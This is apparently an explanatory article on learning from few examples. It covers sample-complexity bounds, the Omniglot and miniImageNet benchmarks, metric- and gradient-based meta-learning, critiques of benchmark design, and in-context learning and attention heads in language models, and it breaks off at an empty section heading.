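# Learning from small numbers of examples: few-shot learning, one-shot learning and learning from human critique

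## What it means to learn from few examples

In few-shot learning, a machine learning model learns a new task from a handful of examples. In one-shot learning, it gets a single example, or one of each class if the task is classification. An ordinary image classifier trains on hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures of each category, but for many tasks that much data isn't available. In their survey *Generalizing from a Few Examples*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) mention drug discovery, where chemists have few clinical records for any new molecule. A rare disease may have only a few known patients, and the owner of a household robot might show it a chore once but probably not a thousand times.

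Few-shot systems work, sometimes very well, which raises the question of where they get the information that the examples leave out. When a system reads scans or moves a heavy robot arm, a more important question is how anyone can know that it is reliable after learning from so little data.

### How a model learns, and how it memorizes

Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, starts from inputs that someone has paired with the right answers. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern neural network has millions or billions of them. Training runs an example through the formula, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this many times. This lowers the error on the training examples, though the goal is low error on new inputs. With plenty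 of examples, the two errors are nearly the same.

Five examples are too few to determine a model's weights. Suppose someone has three photographs of one kind of mushroom and two of another. One setting of the weights separates them by the shape of the gills, another by the grass that happens to be in the first three pictures, and another by the brightness of a few pixels. All three settings classify all five photographs correctly, and the photographs give no reason to prefer the gills. A model that fits its examples but fails on new ones has overfitted, and in the extreme case it has memorized them.

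Networks can memorize on a large scale. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that a standard network can fit a training set perfectly even when every label has been replaced with a random one. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on the same small photographs with the same random labels. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set.

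Random labels are an extreme case because there is no rule to find. A flexible network trained on five real examples is in a similar position, because a rule exists but the examples are too few to identify it. The network's confidence then doesn't indicate whether its predictions are right. Disagreement between separately trained copies is a better indicator, and Attri and Guth cite earlier work in which it closely tracked the error rate on new data.

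### How many examples are enough

Learning theory puts a number on the problem. Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 to ask of a learner only that it be "probably approximately correct": it may make some errors, and it may occasionally fail altogether, so long as both risks stay under limits that the user fixes in advance. For a finite list of candidate rules the standard bound, which UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1* credits to Blumer and colleagues (1987), is

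m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of labelled examples, H is the set of candidate rules the learner chooses from, |H| is the number of rules in H, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε (epsilon) is the highest error rate on new cases that the user will accept, and δ (delta) is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails because the examples happened to be unrepresentative. With at least m examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits them all has an error rate of ε or less.

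University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) outlines the proof. A rule whose error rate exceeds ε gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

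If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the user accepts one error in ten and a one-in-twenty chance of a misleading sample. With a million candidate rules, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Their sum divided by ε is just over 168, so the learner needs 169 examples. With eight candidates, ln|H| falls to 2.1 and the learner needs only 51. Lecture notes from the University of Washington restate the bound in terms of the number of bits needed to write down a rule. Picking one rule out of a million takes about 20 bits and picking one out of eight takes three, and each bit requires about seven examples at this error rate. Narrowing the candidates from a million to eight beforehand therefore supplies about 17 bits and reduces the number of examples needed by 118.

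A learner has to narrow H, the set of candidate rules, before seeing the examples. If someone tests a million rules on the examples and publishes only the eight that fit, H still contains a million rules.

Prior knowledge shrinks only the first term. If it rules out every candidate but one, ln|H| is zero, but ln(1/δ)/ε still comes to about 30 examples. Those examples are needed for confidence in the rule. A rule that is wrong a tenth of the time gets five random cases right with probability 0.59, so five successes are weak evidence that a rule is reliable. The same arithmetic determines how many tests it takes to show that a finished system is reliable. A better learning method does not in general remove this requirement. UW-Madison also gives a lower bound by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), under which some tasks need on the order of (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples whatever the learner does. If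 one kind of case makes up a tenth of the total, a random sample of 25 misses it entirely about 7% of the time, and the learner then has only its prior assumptions to rely on for that kind of case. A system with good prior knowledge may well be right after one example, but it takes more examples to show that it is.

All this assumes that the examples come at random from the same source as the later cases. Five photographs from one camera in one clinic do not meet this assumption if the system is to work in other clinics. Such a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and the bound does not account for it.

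The bound also poorly predicts how many examples networks need. A million 32-bit weights have so many possible settings that the bound would require over 200 million examples at the same ε and δ, but networks often learn from far fewer. The bound covers the worst case, in which the learner might pick any rule that fits, whereas training favours some rules over others. Devansh Arpit and colleagues report in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that researchers generally credit the success of large networks to good generic priors, meaning preferences built into the design before any data arrive.

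### Where the missing information comes from

Wang and colleagues sort few-shot methods by whether they use prior knowledge to add training examples, remove candidate rules, or steer the search among those rules. This knowledge comes from fairly few sources.

Some of this knowledge is built into the model's structure. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture is still a cat on the right. Engineers supply similar knowledge when they add rotated and cropped copies of each photograph to the training data.

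Related tasks are another source of prior knowledge. A network trained to tell hundreds of other characters apart has learned which differences between pen strokes matter. It can apply this to a new alphabet through an embedding, which represents each input as a list of numbers so that similar inputs lie close together. The rule for a new character can then be as simple as "whatever lies nearest to this example", which leaves few candidate rules to choose among.

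Pre-training does the same more broadly. The model first trains on a large amount of other data, such as web text, without being aimed at a particular later task. In robotics, much of the practice can come from simulation, where a controller can fall over a million times using only computing time. The knowledge then comes from the physics that programmers wrote into the simulator, including their mistakes.

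So a one-shot learner has usually had plenty of data before it sees the single example of the new task. The borrowed knowledge can also be wrong for that task, and narrowing the candidates may then have ruled out the correct rule. When no candidate is perfect, the bound in the University of Illinois notes becomes m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)), and it guarantees only that each candidate's error rate on the examples is within ε of its true error rate. For eight candidates, with the same ε and δ as before, this requires 289 examples instead of 51.

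### The standard test

Researchers usually measure few-shot classification with n-way k-shot tests. The system gets k labelled examples of each of n classes, called the support set, and must then sort new items, called the query set, into those classes. Each such round is called an episode. In a 5-way 1-shot test, the support set holds five pictures, one per class, and blind guessing scores 20%. In a 5-way 5-shot test, it holds 25 pictures. IEEE's *Few shot learning* explains that benchmarks draw thousands of episodes from classes that were absent from the system's earlier training, so the system cannot succeed by having memorized the classes.

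The published score is an average over all those episodes, so it measures how well the method learns new tasks of that kind. A hospital with one new task and five examples wants to know how well the system does on that particular task, and a method with a high average can still do very badly on some episodes.

### Where the lesson is kept

A system that has learned something has to store it, and there are three places to do so.

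The first place a model can store what it learns is its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights of an already trained model through further training. The result is stable, and the examples don't have to be supplied again when the model is used. But storing what is learned in the weights takes more work than storing it elsewhere, and it can damage what the model could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

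A language model can also learn from examples in its input. In this approach, called in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model follows their pattern without any change to its weights. This is fast and easy to undo, but the lesson is lost once the text leaves the input. The third option is to store examples or notes outside the network and have the system look up the relevant ones when a new case arrives. Entries are easy to add, and a person can read or delete them. The weak point is retrieval, since an entry has no effect if the lookup misses it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a regular trade-off in which moving from the weights to the store to the input makes lessons easier to add and inspect, but makes recall less dependable and reduces capacity.

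Whether a model learns facts from its prompt or through fine-tuning also affects how it can use them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts both ways. In one dataset, some invented celebrities always appeared with the name first and the description second. The test gave the model a description and four names to choose from. After fine-tuning, the model scored near zero, well below chance, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers in training. With the facts in its prompt, it was nearly always right.

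The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on a larger set of connected made-up facts, and it almost vanished for categories about which the model had only one fact. Fine-tuning matched the prompt, and sometimes beat it, once Lampinen and colleagues had a model spell out the implications of the facts and added these to the training data. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer inputs interfered with the model's performance.

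### What a person can supply

Labels suit tasks with one right answer per input. A robot crossing a room or a model writing a long proof makes many choices in a row, and reinforcement learning provides the terms for describing such tasks. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, and a reward is a number that scores the result, say 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. The system tries things, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. It doesn't need to be shown the right action, but someone has to define the reward. That is hard to do in code for a goal like a tidy kitchen or a fair summary, so researchers try to infer the reward from what people do and say.

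A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and richer questions can yield more. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for sorting words into positive and negative, using simulated annotators built from human ratings. Asking for the most positive or most negative of four words, together with its label, can yield up to three bits. To reach 75% accuracy, the learner needed 1,310 plain labels, 468 of these selections, or 191 full rankings of four words. But people take longer to answer richer questions. At the response times the researchers measured, the labels would take about 95 minutes, the selections 51 and the rankings 55.

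A preference says which of two attempts is better, and like a yes-or-no label it carries at most one bit. A demonstration is a recording of the task done correctly, and the system can copy it action by action (behavioural cloning) or use it as evidence about the reward. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat both signals as choices from a set of options. In their model, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. A comparison has two options, and the choice between them divides the possible reward functions into two groups and rules out one. A demonstrator implicitly chooses one path over every other path, which usually rules out far more reward functions.

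Demonstrations show a person's preferences only implicitly, so the learner can misread them. If a person steers a robot around a rug, the learner may conclude that rugs are bad, but that inference fails if the direct path was blocked. People also make mistakes when demonstrating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulates these mistakes as poorly chosen actions, whereas a mistake in a comparison would be a flipped answer.

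A critique is feedback about what is wrong with an attempt or how to improve it. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analyze how much critiques can help in a stylized problem where the learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, with |S| possibilities at each step. Their measure of difficulty roughly tracks how many informative attempts the learner needs. The table shows the measure's growth rate and the value of that rate for five steps with ten possibilities each, ignoring constant factors.

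| Feedback after each attempt | Growth | Five steps, ten possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Most of the gain comes from the second row, where the feedback only points out the first mistake. The learner can then work out one step at a time, so the search no longer grows exponentially with the length of the solution. The calculation assumes that the feedback is right on average and that the learner can interpret it. Feedback such as "the third step divides by zero" doesn't help a system that cannot connect it to the third step. Large language models learn to make that connection in pre-training.

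## Recognizing handwritten characters and images from one example

In one-shot image classification, a classifier gets one labelled picture of each class. Research on this kind of learning has relied heavily on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used it to compare machines with people in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). The paper's supplementary material describes how they made the set. They took printed alphabets from omniglot.com, including Hebrew, Korean and the invented script from the cartoon series Futurama, and paid people online to copy the characters with a mouse or trackpad. Twenty people drew each character, and the software recorded the path of each stroke as well as the finished picture.

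Lake and colleagues set aside 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, for systems to learn about handwriting in general, and took the tests from the other 20 alphabets. In each trial, the system gets one drawing of each of 20 characters from the same unfamiliar alphabet and has to identify which of them a second person has drawn. On this 20-way 1-shot test, random guessing is wrong 95% of the time, and a program that only measures the distance between the shapes is wrong 38.8% of the time. Forty people took the test and were wrong 4.5% of the time.

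### Inferring the pen strokes

Bayesian program learning, proposed by Lake and colleagues, represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program fixes the number of strokes and builds each stroke from simple pen movements. It also specifies whether each stroke begins at the start of an earlier stroke, at the end of one, at a point along one, or at a position independent of them. Running the program again with small random changes in shape, size and position produces another drawing of the same character, much as a person's handwriting varies.

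The system uses pen recordings of the background alphabets to learn which programs are more plausible. Lake and colleagues cut these recordings into about 55,000 short movements, sorted the movements into 1,250 basic types, and counted how often one type follows another. They also estimated how strokes connect (half of them begin somewhere along an earlier stroke) and how much a character varies between drawings.

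A test picture shows only ink, so the system has to infer the strokes. It thins the lines to a width of one pixel and traces them with many random walks, which tend to go straight at junctions. Each walk gives a candidate program. The system keeps the five that best combine a plausible way of writing with a close match to the picture, then fine-tunes them.

To classify a new drawing, the system takes the programs it found for each of the 20 examples and adjusts their strokes to fit the new drawing as well as possible. A good fit gives a high value of P(new | example), the probability of the new drawing if it shows the same character as the example. The system also fits the new drawing's programs to each example. It then picks the example with the highest value of

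log P(new | example) + log P(example | new) − log P(example)

The two-way comparison did better in pilot tests than the first term alone. Both would give the same answer if the search for programs were perfect, but the search is approximate.

Bayesian program learning had an error rate of 3.3%, against 4.5% for people. As Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum point out in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), the people answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so 4.5% is an upper limit on human error, and the comparison doesn't show that the program recognizes characters better than people do. The neural networks of the time did worse. A convolutional network trained to distinguish the 964 background characters had an error rate of 13.5%, and a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two pictures show the same thing, had one of 8.0%.

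Lake and colleagues then removed parts of their model to find out which ones mattered. The error rate rose to 11.0% when they replaced the learned amounts of variation between drawings with values three times too large. It rose to 14.0% when the model had to draw each character as one continuous curve instead of assembling it from strokes. Cutting the background alphabets from 30 to five had much less effect, with an error rate of 4.3% for one set of five and 4.0% for another. The ordinary convolutional network's error rate rose to 24.0% and 22.3% with the same sets. In a drawing test, people and the model each produced nine new versions of a character from one example. Human judges identified the model's drawings 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

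Most of the information missing from the single example comes from the designers, who built into the model the assumption that characters consist of strokes, and from recordings of pens in motion. This restricts the candidate rules to things that a hand would plausibly draw, but it also ties the method to handwriting. Even for handwriting, Lake and colleagues note, the model does not explicitly represent parallel lines, symmetry or the optional crossbar in a 7. Someone would have to write an equally good account of how photographs of dogs arise before the method could learn a breed from one photograph.

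### Training on many small practice tasks

A network can instead learn from practice how to use a single example. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) reasoned that training should take the same form as the test. They picked a few classes at random from the training data, took one or a few pictures of each as a support set, and had the network classify other pictures of those classes. They then adjusted the weights to reduce its errors. The next practice task, or episode, used different classes. Because the classes keep changing, memorizing any one of them helps little, and the average error falls only if the network learns an embedding that separates classes in general. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

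A Matching Network compares the query with every support example. It gives example i the weight

aᵢ = exp(cos(q, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, xⱼ))

where q and xᵢ are the embeddings of the query and the example, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The weights sum to 1, and the probability of a class is the total weight of its examples. Adding a class takes only a new example in the support set and no further training, though this doesn't settle how a classifier should keep gaining classes for years.

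Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the comparison. A Prototypical Network averages the embeddings of each class's support examples into a single point, the prototype, and compares the query only with the prototypes:

P(class k | query) = exp(−d(q, cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(q, cⱼ))

Here cₖ is the prototype of class k and d is the squared straight-line distance. With one example per class, the prototype is that example, so the two methods differ only in how they measure distance. Snell and colleagues found that squared distance worked much better than cosine distance. It also helped to make training harder than the test, so for Omniglot they trained with 60 classes per episode and tested with five or 20.

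On the version of Omniglot that Vinyals and colleagues used, Matching Networks classified 93.8% of queries correctly in 20-way 1-shot tests, and Prototypical Networks 96.0%. Photographs were much harder to classify. Vinyals and colleagues also assembled miniImageNet, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes that fits on an ordinary machine. Later researchers mostly train on 64 of its classes, use 16 to tune their methods, and test on the remaining 20. In 5-way 1-shot tests on this split, where guessing gives 20%, Matching Networks scored about 44% and Prototypical Networks 49.4%. With five examples per class, Prototypical Networks reached 68.2%.

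### How one bad example can reverse the answer

A small calculation shows how a Prototypical Network classifies a query and how easily it can go wrong. Suppose the embedding has only two dimensions. Class A has support examples at (0, 0) and (2, 0), so its prototype is at (1, 0). Class B has support examples at (3, 1) and (3, 3), so its prototype is at (3, 2). The query is at (2, 0.5).

The squared distance from the query to A's prototype is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and the squared distance to B's is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. The probability of A is therefore

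e^(−1.25) / (e^(−1.25) + e^(−3.25)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88

Suppose A's second example is an unusual picture, or has the wrong label, and lies at (−2, 0) instead of (2, 0). A's prototype moves to (−1, 0), and its squared distance from the query grows to 9.25. The probability of A drops to 1 / (1 + e^6), or about 0.002. One bad example out of four has changed the network's answer to B, with a probability of more than 99%.

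The problem can't be detected from the support set, because A's two examples are exactly as far apart as before and the class looks no more scattered. Comparing the query with each example separately, as Matching Networks do, doesn't solve the problem either. With the same squared distances, the probability of A would fall from 0.73 to 0.05.

More examples help because each one has less influence on the average. If A had five examples with the same original average and one of them moved by the same four units, the probability of A would be 0.44, which is close to a coin toss. With ten examples it would be 0.74, and the answer would still be right. A person who can supply only one or two pictures would benefit from choosing typical ones and checking the labels twice.

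### A starting point that is easy to adjust

Matching and Prototypical Networks leave their weights alone when a new task arrives. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed changing the weights, but from a starting point that makes a very small change sufficient. Their method, MAML for short, has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model takes a training step on the few examples of a task i:

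θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ stands for the starting weights and Lᵢ for the error on task i. The gradient ∇Lᵢ points in the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then tests the adjusted weights θ′ᵢ on other examples of the same task, adds up the errors over several tasks, and moves the starting point so as to reduce the total:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

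β is the step size of the outer loop, and this gradient is taken with respect to θ. MAML thus minimizes the error after adjustment, whereas ordinary training on the same tasks minimizes the error before it.

Ordinary training and MAML settle at different starting points even in a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose two tasks have errors 4θ² and (θ − 1)². Ordinary training on both settles at θ = 0.2, where the errors total 0.80. One step on each task separately, with step size α = 0.1, reduces the total to 0.42. MAML settles at θ = 0.8, where the total is 2.60 before any adjustment but 0.13 after one step on each task. The first task's error curve is steep, so a single step removes most of its error from almost any starting point. The better starting point is therefore close to the optimum of the second task, on which each step makes less progress.

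Finn and colleagues demonstrated the effect with sine waves. They gave a network a few points from a wave of unknown height and phase and had it predict the rest. A network trained in the ordinary way on many such waves could not adapt to a new one from so few points, because the training waves had different values at the same input. The MAML network could adapt, and it reconstructed the whole wave even when all the points lay in one half of the range, so it had learned that the curves repeat.

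On images, MAML performed about as well as Prototypical Networks, scoring 95.8% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot and 48.7% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. The outer gradient has to pass through the inner step, which requires second derivatives and slows training. Leaving out the second derivatives lowered miniImageNet accuracy only slightly, to 48.1%. MAML is attractive because it works with any model that learns by gradient steps. In the same paper, simulated robots learned to run in a new direction or at a new speed after a few updates.

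### An easier test than the original

These networks were tested differently from Bayesian program learning, so their 96% accuracy on 20 unfamiliar characters doesn't show that they perform similarly. Vinyals and colleagues mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart than characters from one alphabet. They also trained on more characters and quadrupled their number by counting each character turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a new one. The experiments with MAML and Prototypical Networks used the same procedure.

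In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues therefore retrained Prototypical Networks under several sets of conditions, including those of the original test. The table compares the networks' error rates with those of Bayesian program learning, which has results only for the original conditions.

| 20-way 1-shot test | Character classes for training | Prototypical Networks | Bayesian program learning |
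|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed alphabets, with rotated copies | 4,800 | 4.0% | – |
| One alphabet, with rotated copies | 3,856 | 6.0% | – |
| One alphabet, original conditions | 964 | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| One alphabet, five background alphabets | about 146 | about 30% | about 4% |

The network's error rate depends heavily on how many other characters it has trained on. A person usually knows only one or a few alphabets, so the last row is closest to a human learner's situation, and there the network makes about seven times as many errors as the model with built-in strokes. A network can do very well even within one alphabet if it trains on enough artificial variety. Lake and colleagues cite one that compares two pictures in repeated glances and had an error rate of 1.5% after training on rotated and distorted copies. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), most published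 work still used the easier test, which mixes alphabets, and Bayesian program learning still had the best result on the original test among systems trained without rotated or distorted copies.

The retrained networks' results also hint that meta-learning itself may have helped little. Under the original conditions, the Prototypical Network's error rate of 13.7% was no better than the 13.5% of an ordinary convolutional network from 2015, which had not been trained on episodes. With five background alphabets, the ordinary network had the lower error rate.

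### Whether practice tasks are necessary

Experiments on photographs raised the same doubt. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained a network without episodes, to sort pictures into all 64 training classes of miniImageNet at once, as in ordinary image classification, and then froze it. For each test task, the researchers embedded the support pictures with this network and fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings, which takes very little computation. The scores below are for 5-way tests on miniImageNet.

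| Method | Network | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 4 small layers | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Prototypical Networks | 4 small layers | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| MetaOptNet, a later meta-learning method | 12 layers | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary pre-training and a linear classifier | 12 layers | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 12 layers | 64.8% | 82.1% |

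The plain method roughly ties with MetaOptNet, which used the same 12-layer network. Both are far ahead of the 2017 results, and much of that progress probably came from larger networks and better training more than from cleverer ways of practising. Self-distillation trains a second, identical network to match the first one's output probabilities as well as the correct labels. It added nearly three points with one example per class. Tian and colleagues conclude that a good embedding matters more than a sophisticated meta-learning algorithm. They also cite earlier work that attributes MAML's success mainly to reusing features across tasks, and only in small part to learning each new task rapidly.

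*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) had reached a similar result by comparing methods under the same conditions. With a deeper network, a plain baseline was competitive with the leading meta-learning methods on miniImageNet and on a set of bird photographs. When the new classes came from a different domain than the training classes, the baseline outperformed all the meta-learning methods tested.

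In *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend meta-learning, arguing that the comparison favours plain training. Plain training needs labels that tell all the classes apart, while a meta-learning episode needs only labels that separate its own few classes. They compared the two on Omniglot after corrupting some of the labels. With correct labels, plain training and MAML both scored about 94.5% in 5-way 1-shot tests. With 30% of the labels wrong, plain training fell to 64.7% and MAML only to 80.7%. The wrong labels disturbed every layer of the plain network, but in MAML they mostly affected the last layer, which changes with each task anyway. This gives MAML an advantage when labels are cheap or automatic. When labels are clean, plain training seems the sensible first choice because it is simpler.

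### What the pre-training pictures contribute

All these methods first train on many labelled pictures of the same kind as the test pictures. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (September 2026), Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego measured how much this training helps. Their eight datasets were Omniglot, three other sets of characters or symbols, music notation, medical scans, and two sets of everyday photographs, including miniImageNet. They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks (which learn the comparison function itself) with 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 examples per class.

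Each network was trained under three conditions: on each task's support set alone, after pre-training on other classes from the same dataset (as standard benchmarks allow), and after pre-training on one of the other datasets. Compared with no pre-training, pre-training on the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points, and pre-training on a different dataset raised it by 23.75. Standard benchmarks therefore overstate accuracy by an average of 9.66 points for users who have no pictures of the same kind to pre-train on.

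On Omniglot, with five classes and one example of each, accuracy was 62.3% after pre-training on other Omniglot characters and averaged 43.4% after pre-training on the other seven datasets. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues used one image size and one training procedure throughout, so these numbers are not comparable with the published scores above 95%. For everyday photographs, the gap was two to three points, but pre-training of any kind added only about ten points there.

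The average over seven sources obscures large differences between them. With 20 Omniglot characters and five examples of each, pre-training on other Omniglot characters gave 61.7% accuracy, while the other sources gave between 45.5% and 72.6%, so at least one outside dataset was better preparation than Omniglot itself. A source's usefulness therefore depends on more than its similarity to the target task.

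### Why separate classes are not enough

Keeping the training and test classes separate prevents a network from memorizing the test classes, but the two sets are still very similar. Every Omniglot character is a thin dark line on a white background, drawn with the same online tool. After pre-training on hundreds of these characters, a network has already learned most of what it needs to recognize a new one from a single example. miniImageNet also contains closely related classes, such as house finch and robin, or catamaran and yawl.

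Galan-Cuenca and colleagues explain this with a bound from domain adaptation theory. Roughly, the error on the new tasks is at most the sum of the error on the practice tasks, a term for how differently the network represents the two kinds of pictures, and the error that no single embedding could avoid across both. When both sets of tasks come from one dataset, the difference term is unrealistically small even if their classes are separate, because pictures from one dataset look alike whatever their labels. The bound doesn't strictly apply to few-shot tests with separate classes, and they offer it only as a guide.

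When Vinyals and colleagues introduced Matching Networks, they warned that the method would fail on tasks far from the ones it had trained on. In one of their experiments, they gave a standard image network 5-way 1-shot tests on classes it had not trained on. It scored 87.6% when these classes were chosen at random and 59.8% when they were all the dog classes in the dataset. Dogs resemble one another, which explains part of the drop, but this network had also never had to tell dogs apart. Even handwritten digits were difficult for Matching Networks trained on Omniglot characters, which scored 72% on ten classes. Topollai and Choromanska (2025), in *Task-Level Contrastiveness for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, still describe the standard methods as adapting well only to tasks that resemble their training tasks.

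How much this matters depends on the user. An archive that wants to transcribe an unfamiliar script can pre-train on dozens of other scripts, so the usual Omniglot score is a fair guide. A clinic with five scans of a rare condition from an uncommon type of scanner probably has no large labelled collection of similar scans to pre-train on. It should expect results closer to the lower figures, but it can't use the benchmark to estimate how close.

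### Making do without the right pictures

When a network cannot be pre-trained on pictures of the same kind as those it must classify, training it further on the support set recovers some of the lost performance. In experiments by Galan-Cuenca and colleagues, networks pre-trained on other kinds of pictures gained 3.80 points from this further training with one example per class and 10.15 points with ten. Networks pre-trained on the same kind gained little, and with one example per class they lost 0.45 points on average, perhaps because they overfitted to the support set.

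The pre-training pictures don't need labels either. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues treated each unlabelled picture as its own class. They put slightly cropped, rotated, blurred or recoloured copies in the support set and used the original as the query, so the network had to match each picture with its altered copies. Pre-training this way and then training on the support set raised accuracy by 27.71 points over no pre-training, almost the same as the 27.97 points from labelled pictures. Grouping similar pictures into artificial classes raised it by 24.98 points.

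The best source collection beat the worst by an average of 11.2 points. Training a network on every candidate would show which is best but would take a lot of computation. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues instead computed measures of similarity between datasets, such as how far their embeddings overlap and how many pictures they have per class. No single measure predicted the benefit well, but a score combining them had a correlation of 0.75 with the actual gain, and its top-ranked source was typically within 1.37 points of the best one. However, they chose this score because it fit the gains measured among the same eight datasets, so it may do less well on kinds of pictures unlike those in the datasets.

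## Language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt

Large language models can often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Image classifiers do best when they have pre-trained on pictures like those they must later sort, and language models pre-train on so much text that some of it usually resembles the new task. Pre-training only teaches the model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In-context learning emerged from this training without anyone designing for it.

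### What examples did for GPT-3

The ability became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as fit into its input of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
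|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The examples did different things for different tasks. In LAMBADA, many continuations of the passage make sense, and the examples show that the answer must be exactly one word. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because it needs several to recognize the pattern. In TriviaQA, the examples contain other questions, so GPT-3 still has to have the answer in its weights, and examples added only seven points.

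Removing symbols inserted into a word looks more like learning. GPT-3 could rarely turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession" from an instruction alone, and Brown and colleagues thought such an artificial task was unlikely to appear in the training text. With 100 examples, it succeeded two times out of three. The same number of examples did not enable it to reverse words. A typical token covers most of a word, which hides the individual letters, and examples don't help when the model can't carry out the operation.

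### Attention heads that continue a pattern

GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information from those with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one kind of head is responsible for most in-context learning.

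Suppose a story mentions someone called Vessarin Tolk, and some pages later the text reaches "Vessarin" again. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, so "Tolk" is marked as following "Vessarin". An induction head in a later layer uses that mark to locate "Tolk" and raises its probability as the next token. This works for names that weren't in the model's training data. If the head also matches tokens that are similar but not identical, it can continue looser patterns, such as a list of English words with their French translations.

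Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved, and architecture changes that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from measuring whether it can solve a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt, using 12 models with up to seven billion weights. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task. To find function vector heads, they shuffled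 the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers, and checked whether the right answer became more probable.

Disabling function vector heads severely reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads seemed to have the same effect, but some heads play both roles. When Yin and Steinhardt left those heads on and disabled the other induction heads, the effect in models with more than a billion weights was about as small as that of disabling random heads. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and none changed the other way. Induction heads, which do simple copying, may therefore be a stage in the development of function vector heads, which matter more for few-shot tasks.

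### Inferring which task is meant

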